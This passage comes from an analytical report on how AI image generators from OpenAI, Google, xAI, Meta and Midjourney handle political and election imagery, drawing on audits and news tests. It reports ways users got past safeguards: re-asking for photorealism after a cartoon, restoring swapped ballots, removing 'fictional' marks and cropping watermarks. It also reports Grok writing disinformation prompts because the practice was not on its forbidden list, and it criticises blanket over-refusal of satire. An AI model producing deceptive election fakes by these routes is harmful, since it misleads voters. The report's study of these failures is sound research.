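Both results depend on a weak detector. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-made, it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real images (5.2% of the whole set). That false alarm rate, about one in ten, is higher than the 6.1% it flagged in the campaigns. It also missed about a third of the AI images, so the true share could be lower or higher. Some of the 505 posts may have had nothing to disclose, and others may have been cartoons that no one would mistake for a photograph. The count also leaves out video, the format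 of Paxton's advert.

Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026 and in which AI might have played a part. Full Fact was certain of AI's role in only 33. Of the 112, 71 involved politics, often fake announcements by politicians such as Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The researchers judged 94 of the 112 substantively false or misleading. That proportion is high partly because fact-checkers look for misleading claims, so it can't be applied to AI images in general.

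| Count | AI share of images | Openly fabricated | Harmless | Defamatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, United States, 2024 | 12.33% | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Livernoche and colleagues, Canada, 2025 | 5.9% | No figure | 49.4% of AI images benign or non-political | Part of the other 50.6% |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues, United States, 2023–2025 | 6.1% | No figure; no disclosure in 505 posts | No figure | No figure |
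| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, Britain, 2025–2026 | Does not apply | No figure | 66 of 112 with little or no potential for harm | No figure |

None of the four measured how many images were openly fabricated, and the two figures for harmless content measure different things. The Canadian categories sort posts by their apparent purpose. The British team asked whether a claim was substantively false, whether enough people believed it, and whether believers could and would act on it. It counted fake pictures of the former prime minister Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed as harmless because believing them would have little effect. In the Canadian scheme they would probably be "fabricated", the category for images that imitate news.

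Mockery is even harder to classify. The Canadian definition of "benign" includes political satire, while "defamatory" includes mocking a person, so Paxton's advert fits both. Because the defamatory category includes some satire, a developer can't use it to estimate how much satire to refuse. The Prabowo cartoon would presumably count as propaganda, alongside material that is much less open about being fabricated.

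### What the counts leave out about voters

In the Canadian study, AI images drew 0.5% of all views on X, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. These low shares ease the worry about a flood of fakes on that platform, though the realistic "fabricated" images got more views than most other political categories. Fakes with small audiences can matter too. A fake video of the British MP George Freeman defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

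Popularity is also a poor measure of persuasion. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of 239,526 Instagram images from the American election, found that AI content alone didn't attract more engagement, but AI-generated memes did. People may like a meme because they already agree with it. To find out whether a picture changes minds, researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't, and none of these counts includes that comparison.

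The British method also misses any harm from pictures that influence voters without fooling them, because it finds a potential for harm only where people believe something false. Putri gave the cartoon's cuteness as her main reason for choosing a president, and she didn't need to believe anything false about the cartoon to do so.

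## OpenAI's rules, from refusing politicians to turning photographs into cartoons

In 2024 OpenAI's image generator would have refused to draw John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, because it was meant to refuse to draw any politician. By October 2026 it drew candidates readily, even in damaging scenes that never happened. The company has explained most of the changes in between, so its record helps show what a developer gains and loses with each rule.

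### The refusal of all politicians in 2024

OpenAI (2024) published its plans for that year's elections on 15 January. DALL·E, its image generator at the time, declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. The company hoped to prevent misleading deepfakes, large influence operations and chatbots that impersonate candidates. Refusing all such requests suited that aim because OpenAI did not have to guess what each user intended.

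OpenAI estimated that in the month before the American election, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. OpenAI gave the figure as evidence of its work against deepfakes. It shows that many people wanted such pictures, but not how many deceptive fakes the rule prevented, because it includes rejected requests whatever their purpose. A request for a birthday card from Biden counts the same as one for a false arrest of Trump, and a user who tried ten wordings might be counted ten times. The figure may also leave out requests that ChatGPT fulfilled after removing the politician's name.

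In outside tests, the rule worked fairly well on faces. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about the presidential election on four generators in early 2024. ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, blocked all the pictures of candidates, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*. In August, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, sent DALL·E 20 requests based on such claims. DALL·E produced a false picture in two cases, the fewest of the three generators NewsGuard tested.

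CCDH (2024) reported that ChatGPT Plus made misleading images of voters and ballots, although OpenAI had a policy against election disinformation. A rule about real people doesn't apply to such images if they show only anonymous people.

The refusal also stopped political satire. The image generator was supposed to refuse to show Biden as a tortoise, just as it was supposed to refuse to show him in a hospital bed, even though nobody could mistake the tortoise picture for news.

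### Public figures, unless they opt out

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI began replacing DALL·E in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o, then its main model. The new system could make photorealistic pictures, alter photographs that users uploaded and, in many cases, draw a public figure from a written request alone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, explained that the company would no longer block pictures of adult public figures but would let those figures opt out. OpenAI wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses, which the old rule had prevented along with the harmful ones.

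OpenAI now allowed, in principle, a picture of the president in papal robes, but it kept its restrictions on sexual, violent and hateful material. It also still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors. Filters remained for extreme propaganda and in areas open to deepfakes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*.

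Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the change in a post. She wrote that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach that aimed to prevent real-world harm, AI News reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* also quotes her argument that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She conceded that public figures were tricky because news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can overlap. According to BGR, her solution was to let anyone OpenAI's models could depict join an opt-out list, so that the company would not decide who was "important enough" to protect.

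Jang's argument against the old policy of refusal is strong. A few employees in California are badly placed to decide which jokes about an Indian minister are acceptable, and a blanket ban rules out all of them. The argument is weaker as a defence of the opt-out, which lets the target of a joke decide whether it is allowed. A president who hates mockery can opt out and stop ChatGPT from making any more of it. The opt-out also gives presidents no way to allow mockery without leaving themselves open to deceptive fakes. When OpenAI announced the policy, the programmer Simon Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o image generation* whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out.

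As OpenAI described it, the list also lets people choose only whether the generator may depict them at all, so an official can't allow caricatures while blocking fake pictures of his arrest, or block caricatures while allowing flattering pictures. An official who likes being drawn as a soldier or a saint therefore has some reason to stay off the list, which may incidentally protect satire about him.

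Jang wanted the policy to treat everyone equally, whatever their status. That is reasonable for preventing abuse, but status matters for satire, since the public has more reason to mock a minister than a singer. In practice, equal treatment also favours people with staff, because a president's office will hear about an opt-out list, while a newly elected mayor may learn of it only after a fake has spread.

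ChatGPT didn't depict every public figure even after the change. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show 15 politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. The 4o generator allowed about half of them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*. The setting was the same for all 15, so it alone can't explain why some requests failed. Some of those people may have opted out, or the checks may have been inconsistent.

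### Consent in Sora

The Tow Center found Sora, the video app that OpenAI launched in autumn 2025, much stricter than ChatGPT. Sora reversed ChatGPT's default and was meant to block living public figures unless they had opted in by recording their face and voice. People who opted in chose who else could use their likeness, which OpenAI called a "cameo", and could withdraw permission later.

A consent rule makes sense for private people, but for officials it favours praise over mockery. A candidate might approve a heroic video of himself, but few would agree to be ridiculed. A candidate's consent also doesn't stop a video from misleading viewers, as with the dubbed greetings in India.

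Requiring consent also doesn't prevent false videos that show only unnamed people or events, such as a riot or a burning ballot box. NewsGuard found in October 2025 that when its testers asked Sora for videos advancing false claims, Sora produced convincing ones 80% of the time.

### Campaign material at scale

OpenAI has a separate rule for political campaigns. In 2024 it barred people from building applications for campaigning and lobbying, because it did not yet know how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion. The 2026 version bans "scaled campaign messaging", which includes text, sound, images and video for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* says the company wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

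The ban applies to every user and covers both direct and implied advocacy. Campaigns may not use OpenAI's tools to tailor messages to different groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. They may still use the tools for internal memos, research, translation and administration, or to draft a speech that a person will deliver.

Of OpenAI's rules, this one is the most relevant to flattering pictures. If a campaign like Prabowo Subianto's used ChatGPT to make hundreds of cuddly cartoons of its candidate for volunteers to share, it would break the rule, even though the candidate had consented and nobody would mistake the cartoons for photographs. An individual supporter who made one picture of a leader as a muscular soldier presumably would not break it.

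Ken Paxton's dancing advert shows how vague the word "scaled" is, because it was one video that huge numbers of people could watch. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are creating a workflow that makes or adapts messages at scale, or that automates distribution. A single handmade advert might be allowed under that test. But OpenAI also lists campaign "posts" among its examples of prohibited material, without saying how many would break the rule.

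The ban is hard to enforce inside an image generator, which handles one request at a time. OpenAI says it monitors for misuse and can restrict or close accounts. That could catch a user who makes 500 versions of a picture attacking a candidate, but it would probably miss a campaign that makes one picture and has thousands of volunteers post it elsewhere. The only channel OpenAI fully controls is its own advertising space, where it accepts no political adverts.

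### Support for a federal ban with an exception for satire

In May 2024 OpenAI also endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill from six senators that would ban people from distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video about federal candidates in political advertising. The bill has exceptions for satire and parody, and OpenAI praised it for protecting free speech rights under the First Amendment.

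OpenAI endorsed a later version, S. 1213, in the election plan it gave to the press on 27 May 2026, which Axios covered in *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). That version would apply to people who *knowingly* distribute materially deceptive content about federal candidates as part of federal election activity. The worry behind it is widespread, with 62% of voters in a Rainey Center poll choosing false or misleading content as their main concern about AI in politics, according to Campaigns and Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*.

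A law on distribution has an advantage over any rule for generators, because a court can consider the caption, the account and the date. But the bill covers only federal candidates, so it would not help a city mayor, or a private citizen such as Nekima Levy Armstrong, whose arrest photograph the White House altered. It also puts the burden on whoever distributes the picture, which benefits a company that makes the tool.

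### The stylisation rule of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, OpenAI announced in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would now answer some requests for photographs with "cartoonified" illustrations. The rule applies to requests for images that depict election interference or that may discourage people from voting.

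OpenAI says it made the change to reduce the risk that viewers will mistake an imagined scene for "documentary evidence", while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. Josh Lawson, its head of elections, told the technology site CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and make things harder for bad actors.

The reasoning is that people treat a photograph as a sign that the scene existed, because an ordinary photograph requires a camera at a real scene, while a drawing can be entirely imagined. If a stranger posts a photorealistic picture of a man burning ballots, viewers may take it as proof of fraud. If he posts a cartoon of it instead, he makes the same accusation but still needs to find proof.

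A cartoon can still persuade people, as Prabowo's cuddly image apparently did. It can also misinform them, for example by giving the wrong election date. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since its bans on interfering with elections and discouraging people from voting also apply to cartoons. Turning a photograph into a cartoon is therefore an additional safeguard and doesn't make every picture acceptable.

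Taken literally, OpenAI's wording would sort requests for photorealistic pictures like this:

| Requested scene | Would the rule turn it into a cartoon? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger throwing ballots away | Yes | It depicts election interference |
| Immigration officers at a polling station | Yes | It may discourage people from voting |
| A named candidate stuffing a ballot box | Yes | It depicts interference, whoever is responsible |
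| A candidate collapsing on the eve of the vote | Unclear | Supporters might stay at home, but the scene doesn't involve voting |
| A candidate in handcuffs | Probably not | It attacks the candidate without depicting interference |
| A president in papal robes | No | It has no connection with voting |

For the scenes it covers, the rule restricts honest users less than a refusal would. A teacher who wants to illustrate a lesson on voter intimidation still gets a picture. A film-maker who needs a realistic ballot-burning scene can't get one, but few people need one, and a convincing fake could do real damage in the week before an election.

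OpenAI didn't limit the rule to the United States. It also gave no end date, so nothing in the announcement makes the rule lapse after the midterms. The company did not bring back its 2024 refusal to generate images of politicians.

### What happened when reporters asked twice

The rule is useful only if ChatGPT still follows it when a user who has received a cartoon asks for a photograph. Reporters who tried this got opposite results. CNET's reporter received a cartoon, asked for a photorealistic version and was refused. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, describes taking the same two steps for the technology site Gizmodo, but ChatGPT made the photorealistic picture. He thought it looked slightly staged but was plausible enough that he watermarked it before publishing it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight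 back against election deepfakes* agreed with CNET, stating in its headline that the measure "actually works".

The reporters made only a few attempts and asked for different scenes, and image generators can respond differently even to identical requests, so the results can't show how often the rule fails. But a user with no special skill could sometimes get around it by asking again. Pearl said this was his first attempt to make an election interference deepfake, and he called the added friction "a rather thin layer".

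That failure matters for stylisation because the first cartoon shows the user that the system will depict the scene, just not realistically, so asking for more realism is the obvious next step. To prevent this, the software has to assess the follow-up together with the original request, since asking for a more realistic picture is harmless on its own. Even then, a user could take the cartoon to another company's generator. OpenAI's rule can make its own product less useful for deception, which is all Lawson claimed for it.

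### Praise for the safeguards, and false pictures of candidates

In the same month, one outside group praised OpenAI's safeguards and another used its generator to make damaging fakes. On 22 October the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published a repeat of its earlier tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real safety improvements at only one company, which Pearl identifies as OpenAI.

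NewsGuard published its own test six days later. When its testers asked ChatGPT for disparaging pictures of midterm candidates based on false claims, it made them in 80% of cases, according to *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). Sora's 80% a year earlier came from a separate test, and the match is a coincidence.

The two findings are probably consistent because OpenAI's new protection concerns the election, while NewsGuard's requests concerned the candidates. The stylisation rule covers a fake picture of discarded ballots, but usually not one of a candidate in a humiliating situation, which neither depicts interference nor obviously discourages voting. A company can therefore improve a great deal on the first kind of request and still do badly on the second.

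NewsGuard's result also seems to conflict with the 0.35% failure rate that OpenAI reported for political prompts, perhaps because the two organizations used different prompts and definitions of failure. OpenAI counted pictures that break its policy, while NewsGuard counted pictures that repeat a false claim. If OpenAI's policy allows a picture of a candidate in an embarrassing scene, only NewsGuard counts it as a failure. Neither number measures how often ordinary users ask for such pictures or how many voters see them.

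OpenAI's written rules list "deceptive synthetic media" among prohibited campaign uses, so a user who posted one of NewsGuard's pictures as news would probably break them. But the generator would already have made the picture by then. OpenAI could close the account, but the picture would remain in circulation.

In CCDH's 2024 test, ChatGPT blocked pictures of candidates but made misleading ones of ballots. By October 2026, it had a special safeguard for ballots but made false pictures of candidates on request. NewsGuard's 2024 test, in which DALL·E complied in 2 of 20 cases, used claims from the news in general, so the rise from 10% to 80% isn't a clean measure of the policy change. Still, one would expect a rise after a company stops refusing to depict politicians and puts little in place of that rule.

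OpenAI's reason for the stylisation rule applies to candidates too. A believable fake photograph of a senator in handcuffs can pass for documentary evidence as easily as one of burning ballots, and turning either into a cartoon would make it less convincing. Extending the rule would be harder than writing it was, because software can recognise a polling station more easily than it can judge whether a scene is both believable and damaging. The software would mistakenly turn some photorealistic jokes into cartoons, but under the 2024 rule OpenAI would have refused to make those images at all.

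## How Google, xAI, Meta and Midjourney treat the same requests

Anybody ChatGPT refuses can open Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or Midjourney instead, and the companies behind those generators have explained their rules far less than OpenAI has. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared what the big AI companies had published by June. Google had described no guardrails against deceptive pictures from its Gemini chatbot or its Nano Banana image generator. Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards in its own AI products, and xAI had no clear policy on elections. The remaining evidence is the companies' general rules and a handful of outside tests of what their generators make.

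### What the companies forbid

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers its AI tools in general. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and the current version took effect on 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026). Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* cover pictures in more detail than the other two.

| Company | Public figures | Deception | Satire | Sexual images of real people | Glorifying pictures |
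|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No separate rule | Bars impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | Not mentioned, but exceptions are possible for "artistic considerations" | Bars "non-consensual intimate imagery" | Not mentioned |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | No separate rule, but nobody may appear "in a false light" | Bars "deceptively impersonating a real person" | Not mentioned | Bars "undressing or nudifying real persons" | Not mentioned |
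| Midjourney | Bars "offensive or inflammatory images" of them | Bars attempts to "deceive or defraud anyone" | Not mentioned | Bars them and threatens "especially strict action" | Not mentioned, but bars images for political campaigns |

Google forbids "the insulting of others", which on a plain reading rules out most mockery, including a picture of a minister as a donkey. But it may make exceptions for art, or where the public benefit is large enough. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* mention malicious comparisons to animals as an example of attacks on legally protected groups, which don't include ministers. Gemini should also avoid "malicious attacks" on individuals, but Google doesn't explain when mockery becomes malicious.

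xAI's rules probably allow the donkey. "False light" is a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives an offensively misleading impression of somebody, and nobody gets a misleading impression from a donkey. The same words do seem to cover the tears in the White House's version of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. Midjourney's rules probably forbid the donkey, since a cartoonist who draws a minister that way means to offend.

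If the user asks for a leader as a muscular soldier instead, only Midjourney of the three companies has a rule against it, and only when the picture is for a campaign. Midjourney's wording therefore favours people in power, because it lets supporters glorify the president but doesn't let critics ridicule him.

Midjourney refused to depict Xi Jinping, then the only world leader it banned, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). The company's founder, David Holz, wrote that he wanted to "minimize drama" and that satire of Xi could endanger users in China. That danger is a serious reason, but a rule based on it gives the most protection to the rulers who punish mockery most harshly, and any other government could get the same treatment by threatening Midjourney's users.

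In Midjourney's defence, it calls itself a small team, it wants a friendly community, and satirists can use other image generators. That justifies one company's choice, but the defence would fail if the other companies copied the rule, because it depends on satirists having alternatives.

Google's rules on deception have a different weakness. They ban impersonation and misleading claims about government only when the user acts "in order to deceive". That condition works for suspending an account afterward, but it is much less useful for a generator, which has to allow or refuse a request before anyone writes a caption.

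Meta has chosen to deflect a request rather than refuse it in at least one case. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* describes internal guidelines under which a request for a sexualised picture of the singer Taylor Swift could produce a picture of her holding a large fish. When people add photographs of themselves to improve the AI images Meta makes of them, software compares those photographs with live ones from the initial setup to confirm that they show the same person (Meta, 2025). This check does not apply when a stranger requests a picture of a politician by typing the politician's name.

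### Which people the generators will draw

In October 2025, the Tow Center tested six image generators on pictures of 15 well-known people at a protest, and their refusals varied widely. Columbia Journalism Review names five of the six. Grok, xAI's chatbot, refused nobody, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT drew about half of the people. Sora, which had a consent rule, was the strictest. Gemini had been one of the strictest until Google released a new image model that month. It then made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo, who was running for mayor of New York.

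So Google reversed its practice on politicians with a product release. The policy in the table, last modified in December 2024, had never mentioned public figures, so Google left it unchanged. A satirist or an official who wanted to know where Google drew the line would have had to test the generator both before and after the release.

Meta refused only the protest scene with Swift. It may protect singers from fabricated pictures more than it protects presidents, which would be easier to defend than the reverse because the public has less need to mock a singer. Or it may have been guarding against sexual pictures of Swift and blocked a harmless one by mistake. This one refusal isn't enough to tell which.

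Grok and Meta AI both allowed requests to draw Zohran Mamdani, Cuomo's rival, but neither produced someone who looked like him. For a cartoonist, that is about as useful as a refusal. These failures suggest that permissive generators serve critics of famous incumbents better than critics of newcomers, at least until the training data includes enough pictures of the newcomers.

The Tow Center requested the same scene with different people, so its results show which people the generators allow but not which scenes.

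### Requests for false evidence

NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro soon after its release on 20 November 2025 (Chomnalez and Rubinson, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, 2025). The testers chose 30 false claims that had circulated in the previous two months, five from each of six areas, including American politics, European politics and health, and turned each claim into one short prompt. The generator made a convincing picture for every claim on the first attempt, including the nine that involved public figures. One picture showed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, at a government podium, apparently announcing a link between autism and the use of Tylenol during circumcisions.

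The testers picked claims that a picture could plausibly support, so the 100% rate doesn't apply to false claims in general. They also didn't tell the generator that the claims were false. In one prompt, they asked for an MSNBC broadcast reporting that Israel had threatened to assassinate two American commentators. To refuse it, the generator would have had to check the news or treat every fake broadcast as suspect, including one a comedian might want. Google could still have reduced the harm without judging anyone's purpose, for instance by drawing the broadcast as a cartoon or writing "fictional" across it.

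For three of the claims, the generator also added convincing details that nobody had requested. The MSNBC picture included Nicolle Wallace, a real anchor. Another prompt mentioned the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel only by job title, and the generator put her name on an invented social media post. A developer that checks only the names in a prompt would miss both women, so to enforce any rule about real people, it has to inspect the finished picture as well.

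The Brennan Center ran a larger study between February and August 2026, titled *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Co-author Lawrence Norden explained the method to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked chatbots how to make material supporting familiar conspiracy theories about American elections as convincing as possible, and all the chatbots helped. When the researchers then asked for 100 prompts to paste into any image generator, most chatbots declined, but Grok wrote them.

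*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Grok's justification was that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities". In later runs, Grok left out that remark but still wrote the prompts. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence of them, but Norden's team had also looked at the instructions xAI publishes for Grok, and election disinformation was not on the list of forbidden activities.

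All six image tools produced fake election material. Norden said each made "at least a decent number" of deceptive pictures, which shows that no tool was safe but is too vague to rank them. The pictures included a man stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. A rule about depicting officials would not cover most of this material, though Norden noticed that the tools sometimes added real officials unprompted.

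Some of the refusals were easy to get around. Runway's image generator drew the requested scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers gave it that picture and asked. One mode of ChatGPT would make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security only with a mark saying it was fictional, but a faster mode removed the mark on request. By October OpenAI had fixed this, and the faster mode drew a cartoon of the memo instead.

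The researchers repeated their image requests that month. OpenAI's switch to cartoons was the one clear improvement Ahmed and Doyle reported. Two other companies had become worse and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). In April, Meta AI had refused to make a fake executive order restricting postal voting. This time it made one, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini's pictures were more realistic than in the spring and no longer carried a visible watermark.

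Google's removal of its visible watermark matters even to a developer that wants to allow almost everything, because the mark was the simplest sign that a picture was fake. In December 2025, Nano Banana Pro put this mark in the corner of its pictures. NewsGuard's testers could easily crop it out, but that took an extra step. By October 2026, only the invisible mark remained, and Google had also made its fakes more convincing.

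### How seldom three services agreed in 2024

The tests of 2025 and 2026 each show results from one point in time, and a study from the 2024 election gives good reason not to trust a single day's results. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) had GPT-4o turn each of 200 headlines about eight American politicians into two differently worded requests for a photograph. They sent all 400 requests to three services every week for 18 weeks, or 7,200 requests per service.

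| Service | Requests blocked | Did it rewrite requests? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 17.0% | Yes, removing politicians' names |
| Stability AI | 14.8% | No sign of it |
| StarryAI | 0% | No |

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar shares of requests, but when one blocked a request, the other blocked it only about 10% of the time. That is roughly the overlap expected if both had blocked at random, so the two companies evidently had no shared standard for which pictures of politicians were unacceptable.

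The services were also internally inconsistent. Across all of them, only three requests failed every week. One was a request for a picture of Kamala Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden, which OpenAI always blocked. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a headline, it blocked the other wording only 25% of the time. Stability AI treated the two wordings almost identically, but it blocked hardly anything until late October. Then, with no clear change in its stated policy, it began blocking about 64% of requests, 85 times the rate of the week before, and continued until two weeks after the election. Two audits done a week apart, starting in mid-October, would have rated it first as wide open and then as one of the strictest services on the market.

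The 17% for OpenAI also understates how much it blocked, because it counts only open refusals and leaves out rewriting. Of the requests that OpenAI let through, only 1% still contained a politician's name after rewriting, and most of those referred to something like "a man named Vance". Fewer than 1 in 100 of the original requests therefore reached the image generator with the politician's name intact, so in practice OpenAI allowed almost no pictures of politicians.

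Midjourney became much stricter over the course of the year. Early that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested four generators, which produced election disinformation in 41% of attempts overall. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%. Within weeks, Holz said that the company would "put our foot down on it a bit", according to GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics*. When GZERO's reporter then asked for an image of Biden and Trump shaking hands, Midjourney refused. In August, NewsGuard confirmed that Midjourney blocked every request for images of either man.

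The ban followed the bad result, but that doesn't prove the result caused it. The sequence does show how a company can respond to pressure over deceptive pictures by blocking names. Such a block is easy to set up and explain, but it also stopped people who just wanted a picture of a handshake.

Before that, Midjourney sometimes acted only after pictures had spread. In 2023 it banned a user who had posted fabricated pictures of politicians cheating on their partners. Futurism pointed out that the ban came only after the pictures were on Reddit, so others could have been making similar ones unnoticed. The user said the company gave him no direct reason.

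### The limit after Grok's sexualised pictures

Companies disagree about pictures of protests, popes and handshakes, but they now agree, at least in their written policies, that a generator shouldn't make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Google and OpenAI had such restrictions before 2026, and xAI changed its policy after a scandal in January of that year.

According to Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that rates technology for families, people began using Grok's account on X to make sexually explicit fakes, mostly of women and girls, in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that the account published sexualised images of children in the first days of January 2026. xAI's policy already prohibited such images. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, and SiliconANGLE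 (2026) reported that India, France, Canada and the European Union had called for action.

On 14 January, xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block also covered paying subscribers. The company also began blocking the generation of such pictures based on users' locations. Its written rules are now more explicit. An earlier version had one line on privacy and publicity rights and another on pornographic likenesses, while the August 2026 version names undressing and any alteration that puts a real person in "an intimate or sexual context".

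The limit on sexual pictures applies whether or not anyone is deceived. A picture of a minister in a bikini can humiliate her even if nobody believes she posed for it, and labeling it "AI-generated" would barely help. Officials have to put up with more than other people in most respects, but this limit protects a minister as fully as a schoolgirl. That exception is reasonable because a picture of a minister as a donkey can make a point about how she governs, while a sexual picture of her makes the same point badly or not at all.

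The rule does restrict some satire. A president in his underpants is an old joke, and a filter for bikinis and underwear will probably block it even when the picture isn't sexual. This seems acceptable, because a cartoonist can still ridicule the president by showing him in a nappy, a clown suit or a barrel, and the filter doesn't have to distinguish a harmless picture of a man in underwear from an abusive one.

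The companies agree on the rule, but enforcement hasn't been reliable. In April 2026, after an NBC report, X's safety team said it prohibited users from making explicit fakes without consent. Grok's website still hosted sexualised pictures of famous women afterwards, and they disappeared only when journalists asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

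The new block was also narrow, covering harmful edits to real people's photographs only when they changed the person's clothes. Grok still added tears to Levy Armstrong's face when The New York Times tried it later in January. xAI could use much the same controls to block edits that add invented distress to a photograph of an arrest.

### Why the audits say little about satire

NewsGuard and the Brennan Center asked for deceptive pictures, so their tests count every picture as a failure and every refusal as a success. A generator that refused to draw any real person would have scored perfectly on NewsGuard's nine prompts about public figures. It would also have refused to draw the president in papal robes, the donkey and the handshake, but the results would not have shown those refusals. OpenAI's own safety documents wouldn't show them either.

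The other two studies come closer to filling this gap but don't close it. Greene and colleagues based their prompts on news headlines, and many of the requests were innocent, such as one for Tim Walz campaigning in front of lively crowds. Some of the blocked requests must therefore have been legitimate, but the researchers didn't sort them by type of content, which they leave for future work. All of their prompts asked for news photographs, so they didn't test satirical drawings. The Tow Center's protest scene wasn't satirical either.

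The limited evidence on refused satire comes from individual users. The blogger Tim Boucher complained in 2023 that Midjourney had begun blocking satirical prompts about American politicians that had worked a few months earlier. He guessed that they fell under a rule against "disrespectful" portrayals, but he couldn't find any company statement explaining the change. He had good reason to be annoyed, and his experience fits Midjourney's written rules, but it doesn't show how often such refusals happened or whether Midjourney treated both parties alike.

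Testers could easily send each generator pairs of requests about the same official, such as the president as pope and the president in a hospital bed, and ask for each as both a photograph and a drawing. They could add flattering versions and repeat the set with opposition politicians. A good generator would make the picture of the president as pope and refuse or alter the photorealistic one of him in a hospital bed. If a generator treated both requests the same way, that would show its developer was filtering by name rather than by whether the picture was deceptive.

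The testers would have to look at the pictures as well as the refusals. OpenAI's rewriting in 2024 would have counted as permission in a simple tally, even though it removed the president from the joke. The testers would also have to repeat the test over several weeks, because Stability AI changed so suddenly. They should report results for lesser-known officials separately, since a generator may accept a request for a picture of a mayor but fail to make him recognisable.

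Until developers publish such numbers, or let others collect them, a company can look responsible by refusing too much. Midjourney's ban on Biden and Trump would have improved its score in any test of fake election pictures, and its refusal to draw the handshake wouldn't have counted against it.

### Generators that anyone can run

All of these rules depend on a company controlling access to the model. The developer of an open-weight generator publishes its weights, the learned numbers it uses to turn a prompt into a picture, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it privately. Greene and colleagues note that such models either have no guardrails or have ones users can easily remove.

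The study left out models that people run themselves, for three reasons. Ordinary people usually lack the skill or hardware to adapt and run one. Earlier research found that ordinary people, not organised influence campaigns, produce most of the misleading political content on social media. Even Russian and Iranian influence operations had been caught using OpenAI's tools.

The argument from Russia and Iran is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can catch only the operations that use its services. Those running their own models would never appear in its reports. The argument about skill has also lost some force, because people can use an open model without installing anything. StarryAI, which blocked none of the 7,200 requests in the study, offered an adapted version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL as an online service. It could have added a filter like Stability AI's.

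Still, refusals can deter casual users. Somebody who wants a nasty fake and gets a cartoon from ChatGPT may well stop there instead of looking for another generator. Unfortunately, refusals that block satire also mainly affect casual users. A professional cartoonist blocked by Midjourney will find an open model, but somebody with a single joke about the mayor will probably give up.

Open-weight models also make it harder to identify AI pictures by their watermarks. Google and OpenAI can add an invisible watermark because they control the software that produces the file. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip that step, and a check for a watermark such as SynthID will then find nothing.

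## Experiments in which viewers were warned that a video was fake

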